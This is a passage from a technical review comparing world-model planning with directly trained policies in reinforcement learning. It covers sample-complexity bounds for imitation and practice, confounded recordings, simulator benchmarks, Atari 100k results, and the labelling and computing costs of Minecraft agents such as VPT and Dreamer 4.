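The quadratic penalty can also return if the expert's choices vary, as when the demonstrations come from two workers who pass the same shelf on different sides. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed then grows with $H^2$, even for a very simple set of candidate policies. A condition similar to a small $\mu$ avoids this. Human demonstrators do vary, so whether this condition holds matters in practice. When Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot and the Atari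 game BeamRider, the clone's loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the horizon grew (with rewards scaled so that the horizon didn't inflate them). They accept that other teams have found real benefits from corrections, and suggest that the assumptions in this kind of theory are too coarse to explain those benefits.

### What a demonstration is worth

If demonstrations are expensive, a developer may prefer to let the robot practise. Bounds for small finite problems show how much practice replaces one demonstration.

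Rajaraman and colleagues show that a policy cloned from $N$ demonstrations scores, on average, at most about $SH^2/N$ points below the expert, where $S$ is the number of states. A policy table that copies a consistent worker makes mistakes only on squares that no demonstration reached. The worker spends at most about $S/N$ of the time on such squares, and compounding multiplies this by $H^2$. To keep the loss below $L$, the developer needs about $SH^2/L$ demonstrations. The number of actions $A$ doesn't matter, because the demonstrations show the worker's move and nobody has to try the alternatives.

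A robot that learns from its own trials has to try them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that needs about $SAH^3/L^2$ episodes. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, because Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, had already proved a lower bound of the same order. The ratio of episodes to demonstrations is

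$$\frac{SAH^3/L^2}{SH^2/L} = \frac{AH}{L}$$

With four actions, 20 moves and a tolerated loss of one point, one demonstration replaces about 80 ordinary episodes. A floor of 100 squares would require 40,000 demonstrations or 3.2 million episodes. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratio could be 20 or 300 instead of 80. At $118 an hour for teleoperation, a 48-second demonstration costs about $1.57. With a ratio of 80, practice would be cheaper only if an episode cost less than about two cents.

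Both totals are high because they cover the case where the floor changes with every move. If the worker's rule is the same at every step, the bound of Foster and colleagues falls from 40,000 demonstrations to roughly 2,800, again before constants. The number of episodes should fall too, so the ratio between the two totals changes by less than the number of demonstrations does.

The number of episodes that one demonstration replaces also depends on how much loss is tolerated. Halving the tolerated loss doubles the number of demonstrations needed but quadruples the number of episodes. One demonstration is enough to show what to do on a square, whereas learning from episodes requires estimating an average, and the error in that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

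A bigger problem with the comparison is that the cloning bound measures loss against the expert, while the bound for practice measures it against the best possible policy. Suppose the expert scores five points below the optimum. A clone that loses one more point ends up six points short. A robot that learns by practice can reach the same score after about 89,000 episodes, so each demonstration is then worth only about two episodes of practice. Demonstrations are therefore very valuable when the expert is close to optimal, but much less so otherwise.

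### Whether the bigger table needs more data

For a single task, a world model does not need more data than a policy, even though it has more entries. On the floor with 100 squares, four actions and 20 moves, there are 800,000 transition probabilities but only 8,000 action values. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues learns the transition probabilities, yet the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to $S$, not $S^2$. Planning requires only the average value of the squares a move leads to, and that average can be accurate while the individual probabilities are still rough.

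Model-free methods reach the same rate eventually. In the comparison that Zhang and colleagues draw up, one of the best Q-learning algorithms needs about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{L^2} + \frac{SAH^6}{L}$$

episodes. The first term is the optimal rate. The second is a start-up cost, and in the example it comes to 25.6 billion episodes against 3.2 million for the first. But the formula is an upper limit for one algorithm, so it doesn't prove that Q-learning has to be that slow. In small finite problems, then, theory gives a world model an advantage early in training that shrinks as data accumulate.

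Learning a model can save much more data when the problem has a structure the model can exploit. Suppose the warehouse has ten conveyor belts, each either running or stopped, and each belt's next state depends only on itself and one neighbour. The belts have 1,024 possible joint states, but a model can represent them with ten four-row tables for each action. Wen Sun and colleagues, in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2019), constructed problems with this kind of structure in which a model-based method needs a modest number of episodes, while any model-free method needs a number that grows exponentially with the horizon. They define "model-free" narrowly, as a method that gets information about a state only from the values its candidate functions assign to it. Many practical systems don't fit that definition, so the exponential gap may not apply to them.

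Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht found a smaller and perhaps more realistic gap in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019). They studied a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. To judge how good a given controller is, a common model-free method can need at least n times as much data as a model-based one, where n is the number of state variables. For an arm with seven joint angles and seven velocities, n is 14. Intuitively, each step gives a model 14 numbers to learn from, whereas the cost is only one number.

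Reusing data for new tasks is the other large attraction of a world model, but it requires more data at the start. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) studies a robot that first explores without any reward and then has to find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward it is given. According to a survey of such results, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), this multiplies the number of episodes needed by $S$ in finite problems, because the individual probabilities matter after all when the reward can be anything. On 100 squares the robot needs about 100 times as many episodes as for one task, so this approach saves data only if the developer expects more than roughly 100 unrelated tasks.

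That threshold drops sharply if the tasks are fixed in advance. Xuezhou Zhang, Yuzhe Ma and Adish Singla, in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), showed that one round of exploration can serve $N$ such tasks, with the amount of data needed growing only with the logarithm of $N$. A thousand tasks need about seven times the data of a few, instead of a thousand times. Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning and has no world model. The data is reusable because the robot explored widely and recorded what happened, and a model is only one way to use that record.

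### What a world model saves in demonstrations

When a world model is learned first, the most relevant question about data is how many demonstrations a good model makes unnecessary. Rajaraman and colleagues answer it for a perfect model that takes no data to learn.

The method splits the demonstrations into two halves. The robot copies the worker on every square where the first half shows what the worker did. For the remaining squares, it uses the model to calculate how often different policies would visit each square, and picks the policy whose visits best match the second half. The clone's main weakness was that it couldn't get back to the worker's path after leaving it, and the model lets the robot do so. The number of demonstrations needed falls from about $SH^2/L$ to about $SH^{1.5}/L$. The lower bound is $SH/L$, so a better method may exist.

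| What the learner has | Runs needed, before constants | With $S=100$, $A=4$, $H=20$, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | $SH^2/L$ | 40,000 |
| Demonstrations and a perfect world model | Between $SH/L$ and $SH^{1.5}/L$ | 2,000 to 9,000 |
| Its own episodes, with rewards | $SAH^3/L^2$ | 3.2 million |
| Its own episodes, for any later reward | About $S$ times as many | 320 million |

In this example, a perfect model saves between 78% and 95% of the demonstrations. The share rises with the horizon, so a model helps more on long tasks. But Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two candidate policies in which neither exact knowledge of the dynamics nor corrections from the expert improve on ordinary cloning by more than a constant factor. Roughly speaking, if the demonstrations miss the one situation where the two candidates differ, the learner can't tell which of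 them the worker would have followed, however well it knows the floor.

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data With Partial Coverage* (2021), Jonathan Chang and colleagues fit a world model to logs of mediocre behaviour, combine it with a few expert demonstrations, and penalise the policy for going where the model is uncertain. They prove that this can overcome compounding error as long as the logs cover the situations and actions the expert would encounter, even if they cover nothing else. This is probably the closest theory comes to supporting the use of a world model to save money, since only the few demonstrations require skilled labour and anybody can produce the logs.

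### When the recordings leave something out

All the sample counts for practice assume that the robot chooses its own experiments. A log recorded by someone else may contain few of the moves that matter. Theorists measure this mismatch by dividing how often each pair of state and action would occur under the target policy by how often it occurs in the log. The largest of these ratios is the *concentrability coefficient*. If going north from square 72 makes up 5% of the best policy's moves but 0.1% of the moves in the log, the coefficient is at least 50.

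In the formula that Steier uses to organise the literature, a coverage coefficient multiplies the other requirements, so poor coverage raises the need for data however simple the problem is otherwise. If nobody drove north from square 72, the coefficient is infinite, and no method can be sure of improving on the log without further assumptions. The uncertainty penalty that guards against model exploitation also keeps the robot close to what the drivers did.

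Even a log with good coverage can give wrong answers about the effects of actions. Suppose a pipe leaks onto square 58 on half of all days. The workers can see the puddle, but the ceiling camera can't. On 100 dry days they drive straight across and never slip. On 100 wet days they drive around it 90 times, cross it 10 times and slip on 5 of those crossings. The log therefore shows 110 crossings and 5 slips, or 4.5%. A robot that crosses every day would slip on half of the wet days, which is 25% of the time:

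$$p(\text{slip} \mid \text{cross}) = 0.045 \qquad\text{but}\qquad p(\text{slip} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{cross})) = 0.25$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means that someone sets the action from outside instead of observing what the drivers chose. The puddle is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. A world model trained on this log will estimate 4.5% with high confidence, and a bigger log will only narrow the estimate around that wrong value. If the robot had chosen its route at random, the log would have given 25%, so random driving is the best data here even though it looks like the worst data for copying.

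Video of people handling things probably has many hidden causes like this puddle, because it doesn't record touch or force. For example, people put a box back down if it feels too heavy, so the boxes they lift in the footage nearly always come up easily.

Cloning doesn't avoid the problem. A clone that can't see the puddle copies the workers' average and crosses on 55% of all days, wet or dry. It slips on about 14% of days, compared with 2.5% for the workers. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a related failure in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), where extra information in a recording can make a cloned policy worse. If a recording of a driver includes a dashboard light that comes on with the brakes, the policy may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road.

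Pedro Ortega and colleagues found another version in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), in networks that generate actions as part of a sequence. In the log, 100 of the 110 crossings took place on dry days, so a crossing is good evidence that the floor is dry. A network that outputs the action "cross" may treat that action as the same kind of evidence and assign a 91% probability to the floor being dry, when the real probability is still 50%. The remedy is to treat the network's own past actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the floor, and to update its estimate only from what happens next.

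### What a general agent has to know

These results compare methods by how much data they need for a given task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead prove, in *General agents contain world models*, that an agent that can pursue many different goals must have a world model.

The proof infers transition probabilities from the agent's choices between two options. Suppose we want to know how often an eastward move from square 45 succeeds. We give the agent a goal that requires trying the move 20 times, and its first move commits it to one of two outcomes: north means at most $k$ successes, and south means more than $k$. A good agent picks whichever is more likely. Since the real chance of success is 0.9, it goes south when $k$ is 17 and north when $k$ is 18, which shows that about 18 of 20 attempts succeed. Anyone who repeats this for every state, action and landing square can reconstruct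 the transition probabilities without looking inside the agent or at the floor.

For an agent that can handle sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals and whose chance of success is never more than a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible, the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability. With $P = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.045. The bound tightens as the agent gets better or can handle longer sequences. For very rare events it allows a large relative error, so an agent with a limited horizon may know almost nothing about them.

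Richens and colleagues also tested a reconstruction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next state, because such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The original proof also assumed that the agent is deterministic and observes the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. It shows that an agent that randomises still reveals its environment, though less precisely, and that it has to be competent at far fewer goals than the original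 theorem required.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model trained to simulate agents' environments, cites their theorem as a reason to train such models. This goes further than the proof, which concerns what can be inferred from a finished agent's behaviour and would hold equally for an agent that had learned everything from rewards. The theorem doesn't establish that predicting observations is the most data-efficient way to acquire knowledge of the world, or that the agent plans with that knowledge.

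The theorem is most useful for checking claims that a direct method needs little data. A robot trained to imitate 30 trips to one door can make that trip without knowing how slippery square 45 is. If a robot trained on 30 trips can carry out long sequences of unfamiliar instructions all over the building, it must have learned how the building works from other data, most likely in pretraining, which someone also had to collect and process.

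## Controlled comparisons in simulators

Theorems mostly describe the worst case. In a simulator, researchers can give several methods the same recordings and count how often each succeeds. So far, planning with a world model has done best when recordings are scarce or come from a different place than the one used for testing, while directly trained policies have done better when there are plenty of good recordings from the test location. Good and bad versions of the same approach often differ more than the two approaches do.

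### Six methods trained on the same recordings

The most relevant test is in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Sobal and colleagues compared six methods on 23 datasets of varying size and quality, which they generated in a two-room environment and a set of mazes. The datasets contain pictures and moves but no rewards. In the two-room environment, which is the simplest, a dot moves around a 64-by-64-pixel picture, and a wall with one door separates the rooms. The dot starts at a random point and has 200 moves to reach a random point in the other room.

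Even in the "good" data, the dot moves in a roughly constant, randomly chosen direction, with no skilled person steering it. But any path shows how to reach the places it passed through, so software can relabel it as a demonstration for those destinations. *Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning* gets its demonstrations this way, without anyone having to collect them separately. The policy receives the current picture and, as its goal, a later picture from the same path.

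The method with a world model is called PLDM, for "planning with a latent dynamics model". It doesn't predict pictures. An encoder $E$ compresses each picture $o_t$ into a list of numbers, its *latent code* $z_t$, and a predictor $F$ estimates the next code from the current one and the move:

$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_0 = z_0, \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = F(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted codes and the codes of the pictures that followed. With this target alone, an encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every picture the same code. Sobal and colleagues therefore added terms that keep the codes spread out, and another that rewards codes from which a small network can recover the move.

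To reach a goal, the planner encodes a picture of it and searches for the moves whose predicted codes come closest:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert E(o_{\text{goal}}) - \hat z_t \rVert$$

The dot makes only the first move before the planner searches again, and a new kind of task requires only a new formula here.

The strongest competitor, HILP, learns a representation of states in which the distance between two states matches the number of moves needed to get from one to the other. It then trains a policy to move in any given direction within that representation. HILP has no world model in the sense used here.

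| Method | What it learns | Success with good data | Success when no path crossed the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | Goal-conditioned cloning | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | Which states can lead to which goals, then a policy | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | The value of moves for each goal, then a policy | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | Values, plus one policy for sub-goals and one for moves | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | A code that measures distance in moves, then a policy | 100% | 100% |
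| PLDM | A world model, used for planning | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With 3 million good transitions, or about 30,000 paths, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a method trained to predict dynamics can't take full advantage of the paths' quality, whereas a policy can.

In the last column, every recorded path stays inside one room. The cloned policy was never trained on a goal on the other side of the wall, and it almost always failed. The planner can join moves from different paths, but it still failed about two times in three. Its lead over HIQL is also uncertain, because each figure averages three training runs and HIQL's results varied by about 14 points between runs. HILP succeeded every time. Because no recorded path goes through the door, coverage theory can't guarantee this result, so it must come from how HILP's network generalises.

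HILP also did better than the planner when the recorded paths were short. The longest trips take about 90 moves, so a method that trains on paths of 16 moves has to join several together. HILP and the planner both did much better than the other methods on data from a dot that moved randomly and covered little distance.

With only a few thousand transitions, equivalent to a few dozen full-length paths, the planner succeeded almost half the time and beat all five model-free methods. HILP needed more data than any of them.

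The planner also did best in unfamiliar mazes. Sobal and colleagues built mazes on a four-by-four grid and trained each method on random movements in as few as five of them. On new layouts, the planner usually succeeded and the others mostly failed, although every method reached at least 97% success when it trained and tested on a single maze. The model probably transferred when the policies didn't because a push moves the dot in every maze unless a wall is in the way, while the right direction to go depends on the whole layout. The planner also adapted better than HILP to a game of evading a pursuer, after only the sign of its planning objective was reversed.

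The planner's main drawback is speed. It took 13.44 seconds to make 200 moves, about 100 times as long as GCIQL's 0.12 seconds, though that is still 15 moves a second on this small problem. Later planners may not need so much search. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of planner and task and found that 3.3% to 80% of the usual number of candidate sequences was enough, depending on the combination. The success rate fell by at most six percentage points, and it rose in several combinations.

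Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple navigation and that it is unclear whether their findings carry over to physical robots. They expect the lessons about data quality to hold, because recent methods broke down even on these simple tasks. The simulated worlds are also deterministic, and PLDM is the team's own method, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its competitors. LeCun, a co-author, has long argued for learning by prediction. But the team did publish the tests in which PLDM did worse than other methods.

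### Two hours of Atari

These comparisons used fixed recordings, whereas Atari 100k tests how much an agent can learn from a small amount of its own play. The agent gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games (*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, 2026).

Researchers usually rescale the scores so that random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%:

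$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed the benchmark together with SimPLe, an agent that learned to predict the game's frames and then trained a policy on those predictions. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that SimPLe averaged 33%. That was impressive at the time, because earlier model-free agents usually needed many millions of steps.

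Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides replied within months in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). Many model-free agents keep a *replay* memory of past transitions and train on them repeatedly. The paper points out that this memory is already a kind of model. For a stored state and action, it returns exactly what happened next, while a learned model returns an approximation. A model that only generates more transitions from states already in memory may therefore add little except errors. When the researchers made Rainbow, an existing model-free agent, update its network more often for each step of play, it did at least as well as SimPLe overall. The argument doesn't apply when an agent uses its model to look ahead from the current state and compare moves.

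EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, used its model in that way. It searched a tree of possible moves with a learned model and averaged about 190%.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, returned to imagination training. Like PLDM, it predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and it also predicts the reward. Its imagined runs are short and start from remembered moments, so the agent also estimates the reward that would follow each run. Later papers report its score as either 112% or 125%. Its successor is Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent.

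The same year, Max Schwarzer and colleagues published BBF ("bigger, better, faster"), a model-free agent that averaged about 225%. It used a much larger network than earlier model-free agents, updated it eight times per step of play, and periodically reset parts of it to keep it from overfitting to so little data.

| Agent | Year | How it uses a model | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Imagination training | 33% |
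| EfficientZero | 2021 | Tree search | About 190% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Imagination training | 112% or 125% |
| BBF | 2023 | No planning or imagination | About 225% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Imagination training | 146% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Tree search | About 240% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | Imagination training | 157% |

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent in July 2025. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) presents MeanQ-BBF, a model-free agent that beats a scaled-up BBF across the full range of scores. The best model-based and model-free agents have had similar scores since 2023, and their order may depend on the averaging method.

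The mean is a poor guide to typical performance because a few easy games inflate it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for Boxing of 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for a human. DreamerV3 scored 82, a human-normalized score of 683%, so Boxing alone contributes 26 of the 125 points in DreamerV3's mean. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) lists DreamerV3's median as 49%, so in half the games DreamerV3 got less than halfway from random play to human performance. Many recent papers use the *interquartile mean* instead, which averages only the middle half of the scores.

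### The model or the extra computing

Agents with world models learn more from each real step partly because they do more computation per step. SimPLe trained its policy on about 15 million imagined steps, or 150 for each real one. Van Hasselt and colleagues' Rainbow drew 32 stored transitions for each real step, or about 3.2 million in total. BBF, a model-free agent, later matched EfficientZero by using a larger network and still more updates. Much of world models' early advantage probably came from this extra computation, since experience replay could provide it too.

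Computing is only part of the explanation, though. BBF is model-free in that it never plans or trains in imagination, but it is trained partly to predict its own later codes, a method inherited from an earlier agent called SPR. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports average scores of 54% for an improved Rainbow and 65% for SPR. Two newer agents that also learn to predict dynamics, but choose actions from value estimates, reach 91% and 93%. The agents differ in other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of prediction, but they do suggest that prediction can be valuable as a training target even when the agent never uses the predictions to choose a move.

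An agent also can't learn to value an outcome until it has been rewarded for it, however well its model predicts the game. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a road, which random play almost never achieves. DreamerV3 scored 0, compared with 21 for SPR and about 30 for a human.

The gap doesn't seem to close with more play. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports results after 2.5 million steps, 25 times as many as in Atari 100k. DreamerV3 averages 374%, the paper's own agent 254%, and Rainbow 108%. The paper's agent learns from predicted dynamics but doesn't plan. DreamerV3's lead over Rainbow is larger here than in Atari 100k, although theory for small finite problems suggests that a model's advantage should shrink as data accumulate. However, the two comparisons use different sets of games,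 and Rainbow is an old agent.

Atari 100k measures how much experience an agent needs, which matters most when experience is hard to collect, as it is on a robot. It offers little evidence about human labels, because the games provide all the rewards. Each agent also starts from scratch in every game, so the benchmark can't show whether old recordings help with a new task.

### Pretraining on leftover recordings

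In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) pretrained world models on 60,000 recordings of simulated robots with six kinds of body. The recordings contained about 10 million observation-action pairs and no rewards. Curiosity-driven agents with no task produced 10,000 of them. The other 50,000 came from competent agents performing 50 manipulation tasks, with random noise added to their actions. After pretraining, the researchers let agents learn 72 tasks from camera images, with rewards.

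Pretraining a world model on recordings and then training the agent as usual failed on many tasks. A new agent moves clumsily and visits situations that look little like the recordings, so the model predicts them poorly. Further training on the agent's own narrow experience then erases what the model learned from the recordings. Because imagination training starts from situations the agent has already visited, the imagined sequences rarely come close to success.

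Zhao and colleagues added two remedies. *Experience rehearsal* finds old recordings that begin with a similar image and keeps them in the training mix. *Execution guidance* trains a cloned policy on the same recordings and occasionally lets it control the agent for part of an episode, which takes the agent to places it wouldn't reach on its own.

With 150,000 steps of practice per task, the improved method scored nearly twice as much in total as either DreamerV3 or DrQ-v2, a model-free agent, trained from scratch. Those agents needed 500,000 steps to catch up on the locomotion tasks and a million on the manipulation tasks, so the improved method saves about 850,000 steps per manipulation task. If the developer had to record the 10 million pairs, and each took as much effort as a practice step, the savings would make up for the recording after about 12 manipulation tasks. If the log already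 exists, the saving starts with the first task.

Pretraining the world model was enough by itself when the recordings were varied, as in a test with a simulated walker. It wasn't enough on the manipulation tasks, where the recordings were narrower and most of the benefit depended on the two remedies. One of these is behaviour cloning, so even here the recordings were useful partly as demonstrations.

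The data are also more favorable than "uncurated" suggests. Every recording includes the actions, and the manipulation recordings came from agents that had already learned the tasks the new agents had to learn. Videos from the web would have neither advantage. Zhao and colleagues list such data and real-world applications as future work.

### Accurate models that plan badly

Several studies from 2026 found that a more accurate world model often doesn't produce better plans. This doesn't contradict the simulation lemma, which assumes a small error for every action in every state. Training only reduces the average error on the recorded actions, and most planners of this kind measure that error in a representation that the network learned.

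*AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a world model with a small prediction error can still fail to help a planner choose actions. Most of a picture stays the same from one moment to the next, so a model can get a small error by ignoring the action and predicting no change. But it then predicts the same future for every action, so the planner can't use it to compare them.

They tested this with LeWorldModel, a compact world model. A simulated robot arm had to move a cube until the scene matched a goal picture. At each decision, the planner scored 300 candidate action sequences, kept the best 30, drew new candidates similar to those, and repeated the process 30 times. LeWorldModel had the lowest prediction error of the five versions the team compared. It succeeded 73.3% of the time from ordinary starting positions, but only 3.7% when the gripper started away from the cube.

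The team made two fixes. Their model predicts the change in the code instead of the whole next code, and training rewards predictions from which another network can recover the action. With both fixes, success from the hard starts rose to 52.0%, while the one-step prediction error rose by more than half. Each model measures error in its own code, so the two errors aren't strictly comparable. With only the first fix, success rose to 34.7%.

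Qiu and colleagues also ran all 300 candidate sequences in the simulator to measure how good each one was. A model's success was only weakly related to how well it ranked the full set. It depended more on whether the 30 sequences the model kept included one that was nearly the best, which is reasonable because the planner discards the rest.

The repair raised average success in four of five environments, though one of those gains was too small to be sure of. In the fifth, success fell from 94% to 92%. On a real robot arm, the repaired version completed 32 of 45 pick-and-place attempts, compared with 19 for the unrepaired version. People had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals, and the team didn't randomise the order of the trials.

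The paper also includes results for INTACT, which can output an action directly without searching.

| Largest shift of the cube | LeWorldModel | AD-WM | INTACT without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 73.3% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Hard start, no shift | 8.0% | 74.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 68.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.02 | 4.7% | 56.0% | 88.7% |
| 0.03 | 1.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% |
| 0.04 | 0.0% | 25.3% | 10.0% |

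The direct method does much better when the cube is near positions in the training data, but worse once the cube is far enough from them. At the largest shift, even the better method fails three times out of four. Sobal and colleagues found a similar pattern in mazes, though Qiu and colleagues warn that the methods also differ in how they were trained.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another fault in the same base model. The planner minimises the distance between codes, but two points on opposite sides of a wall can have similar codes even when the route between them is long. In that case the planner will steer towards the wall and get stuck there.

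The repair has two parts. First, training feeds the model's predictions back into it for several steps, as the planner does. Second, training teaches the network to estimate whether one state can lead to another within a given number of moves. The labels for this come from the recordings. If the dot reached a point 12 moves later, that point counts as reachable within 15 moves but not within 10. Some of these labels are wrong, because the recordings may miss a shorter route.

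In an environment with a wall, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. The comparison model received the same amount of extra training, so training time doesn't explain the gain. Multi-step prediction alone raised success to 69.6%, and both parts together raised it to 74.8%. The rest of the gain came from using the reachability estimates during the search. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position and the base model already succeeded 91.2% of the time, the repair didn't help. HILP does something similar from the start, which may help explain why it found the door so reliably.

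Li and colleagues also list other researchers' published results for goal-conditioned cloning. Cloning scores 84% on the cube task, compared with 76.0% for the repaired planner, but 75% on Push-T, where the planner scores 90.8%. The test conditions may not match exactly, so small differences mean little. Still, in these figures neither training target is better on both tasks.

Development also costs more if low prediction error doesn't guarantee good plans. A team can measure prediction error on recordings it already has, but it has to let the agent act to measure success. It would therefore need more trials to find out whether another thousand hours of video helped.

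A faster check may be possible. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze trained world models and measured how well a small network could recover the action from the codes before and after a real transition. On the cube task, this measure ranked models by planning success much better than prediction error did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 instead of 0.50 (1 would mean the same order). The check takes a few seconds per model once the codes are stored. A score based mainly on it picked the better of two models 98.8% of the time when their success rates differed by more than five percentage points. But they had fitted the score on models for the same task, and when they applied it unchanged to pairs that included a different family of models, it was right only 68.5% of the time. A team that changes its model design would therefore still need trials to recalibrate the check.

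## Experiments with large collections of game video

The simulator studies used recordings that researchers had made for the purpose and labelled with the agent's moves. Minecraft is a better test of whether unlabelled video can replace labelled play, because people have uploaded a huge amount of Minecraft video and researchers have tried both world models and cloning on related data. Among systems trained only on recordings, those that learn to predict video have the strongest results. But cloning can use unlabelled video too, and in the tests so far both approaches got most of the benefit of labels from about 100 hours of labelled play.

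In the game's survival mode, a player starts with nothing and chops trees for logs. Logs become planks and sticks, and a crafting table turns those into a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe, made from ore smelted in a furnace, can mine diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

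### Cloning a policy from machine-labelled video

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy directly, using video with no record of the players' keys or mouse. The researchers first paid contractors to play Minecraft while software logged every command, and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of that play. They then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web and removed other game modes and footage with overlays such as channel logos, which left about 70,000 clean hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled those hours with actions, and the researchers used behaviour cloning to train a policy on the result.

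The inverse dynamics model examines 128 frames together and infers the action at each one, so it can use frames from after the action. A policy has only the frames up to the present:

$$\text{inverse dynamics: } p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T) \qquad\quad \text{policy: } \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

The inverse dynamics model uses later frames to infer earlier actions, so when a chest opens on the screen, it can infer that the player just clicked on it. Predicting the click before the chest opens is harder because it requires inferring what the player wants, and players have many different goals even though the game's rules are fairly simple. On unseen play, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Baker and colleagues found it about 100 times as data-efficient as a policy cloned from the same recordings.

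That hundredfold advantage applies to identifying the recorded actions. Some of the gap in accuracy between the two networks would remain with any amount of data, since no policy can predict which way a player will turn at a fork. The advantage means that a small labelled set can be used to label much more video, but not that the final agent learns to play from a hundredth of the data.

The cloned policy learned to chop trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Reinforcement learning improved it greatly, using hand-written rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After extra cloning on videos of early play and about 1.4 million practice games, the agent found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games, compared with 15% for human players with the same goal. An untrained network given the same rewards learned almost nothing.

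Without the extra cloning, the agent never learned to smelt iron. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers suspected the main obstacle was "phantom crafting", the original policy's failure to actually craft items.

### What the labels cost

The contractors earned $20 an hour, so 100 hours of labelled play cost $2,000 and 2,000 hours cost $40,000. Paying people to play for all 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million.

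Baker and colleagues also tested how many hours of labelled play they needed. They trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play, labelled the same early-game videos with each model, and cloned a new policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the labelling model was trained on at least 10 hours of play. They began to make crafting tables at 50 hours and improved little after 100. The team concluded that $2,000 of labels would probably have been enough for most of its results.

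Actual spending was higher. Contractors were paid about $160,000 over the whole project, partly because of bugs in the recording software and ideas that the team dropped. Computing probably cost more than the labels. Cloning the main policy took 720 graphics processors about nine days, or 155,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $1 per processor-hour, that is $155,000, nearly four times the $40,000 for labels.

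### Dreamer 4's three phases

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 uses the contractors' play and none of the web video. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings, with no practice in the real game (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

The first phase trains the world model. One network compresses each frame into a code, and a second learns to predict the codes from earlier frames and actions. During training, the second network receives a version of each code that the researchers have mixed with random noise:

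$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_{\text{noise}} + \tau\,z_{\text{true}}$$

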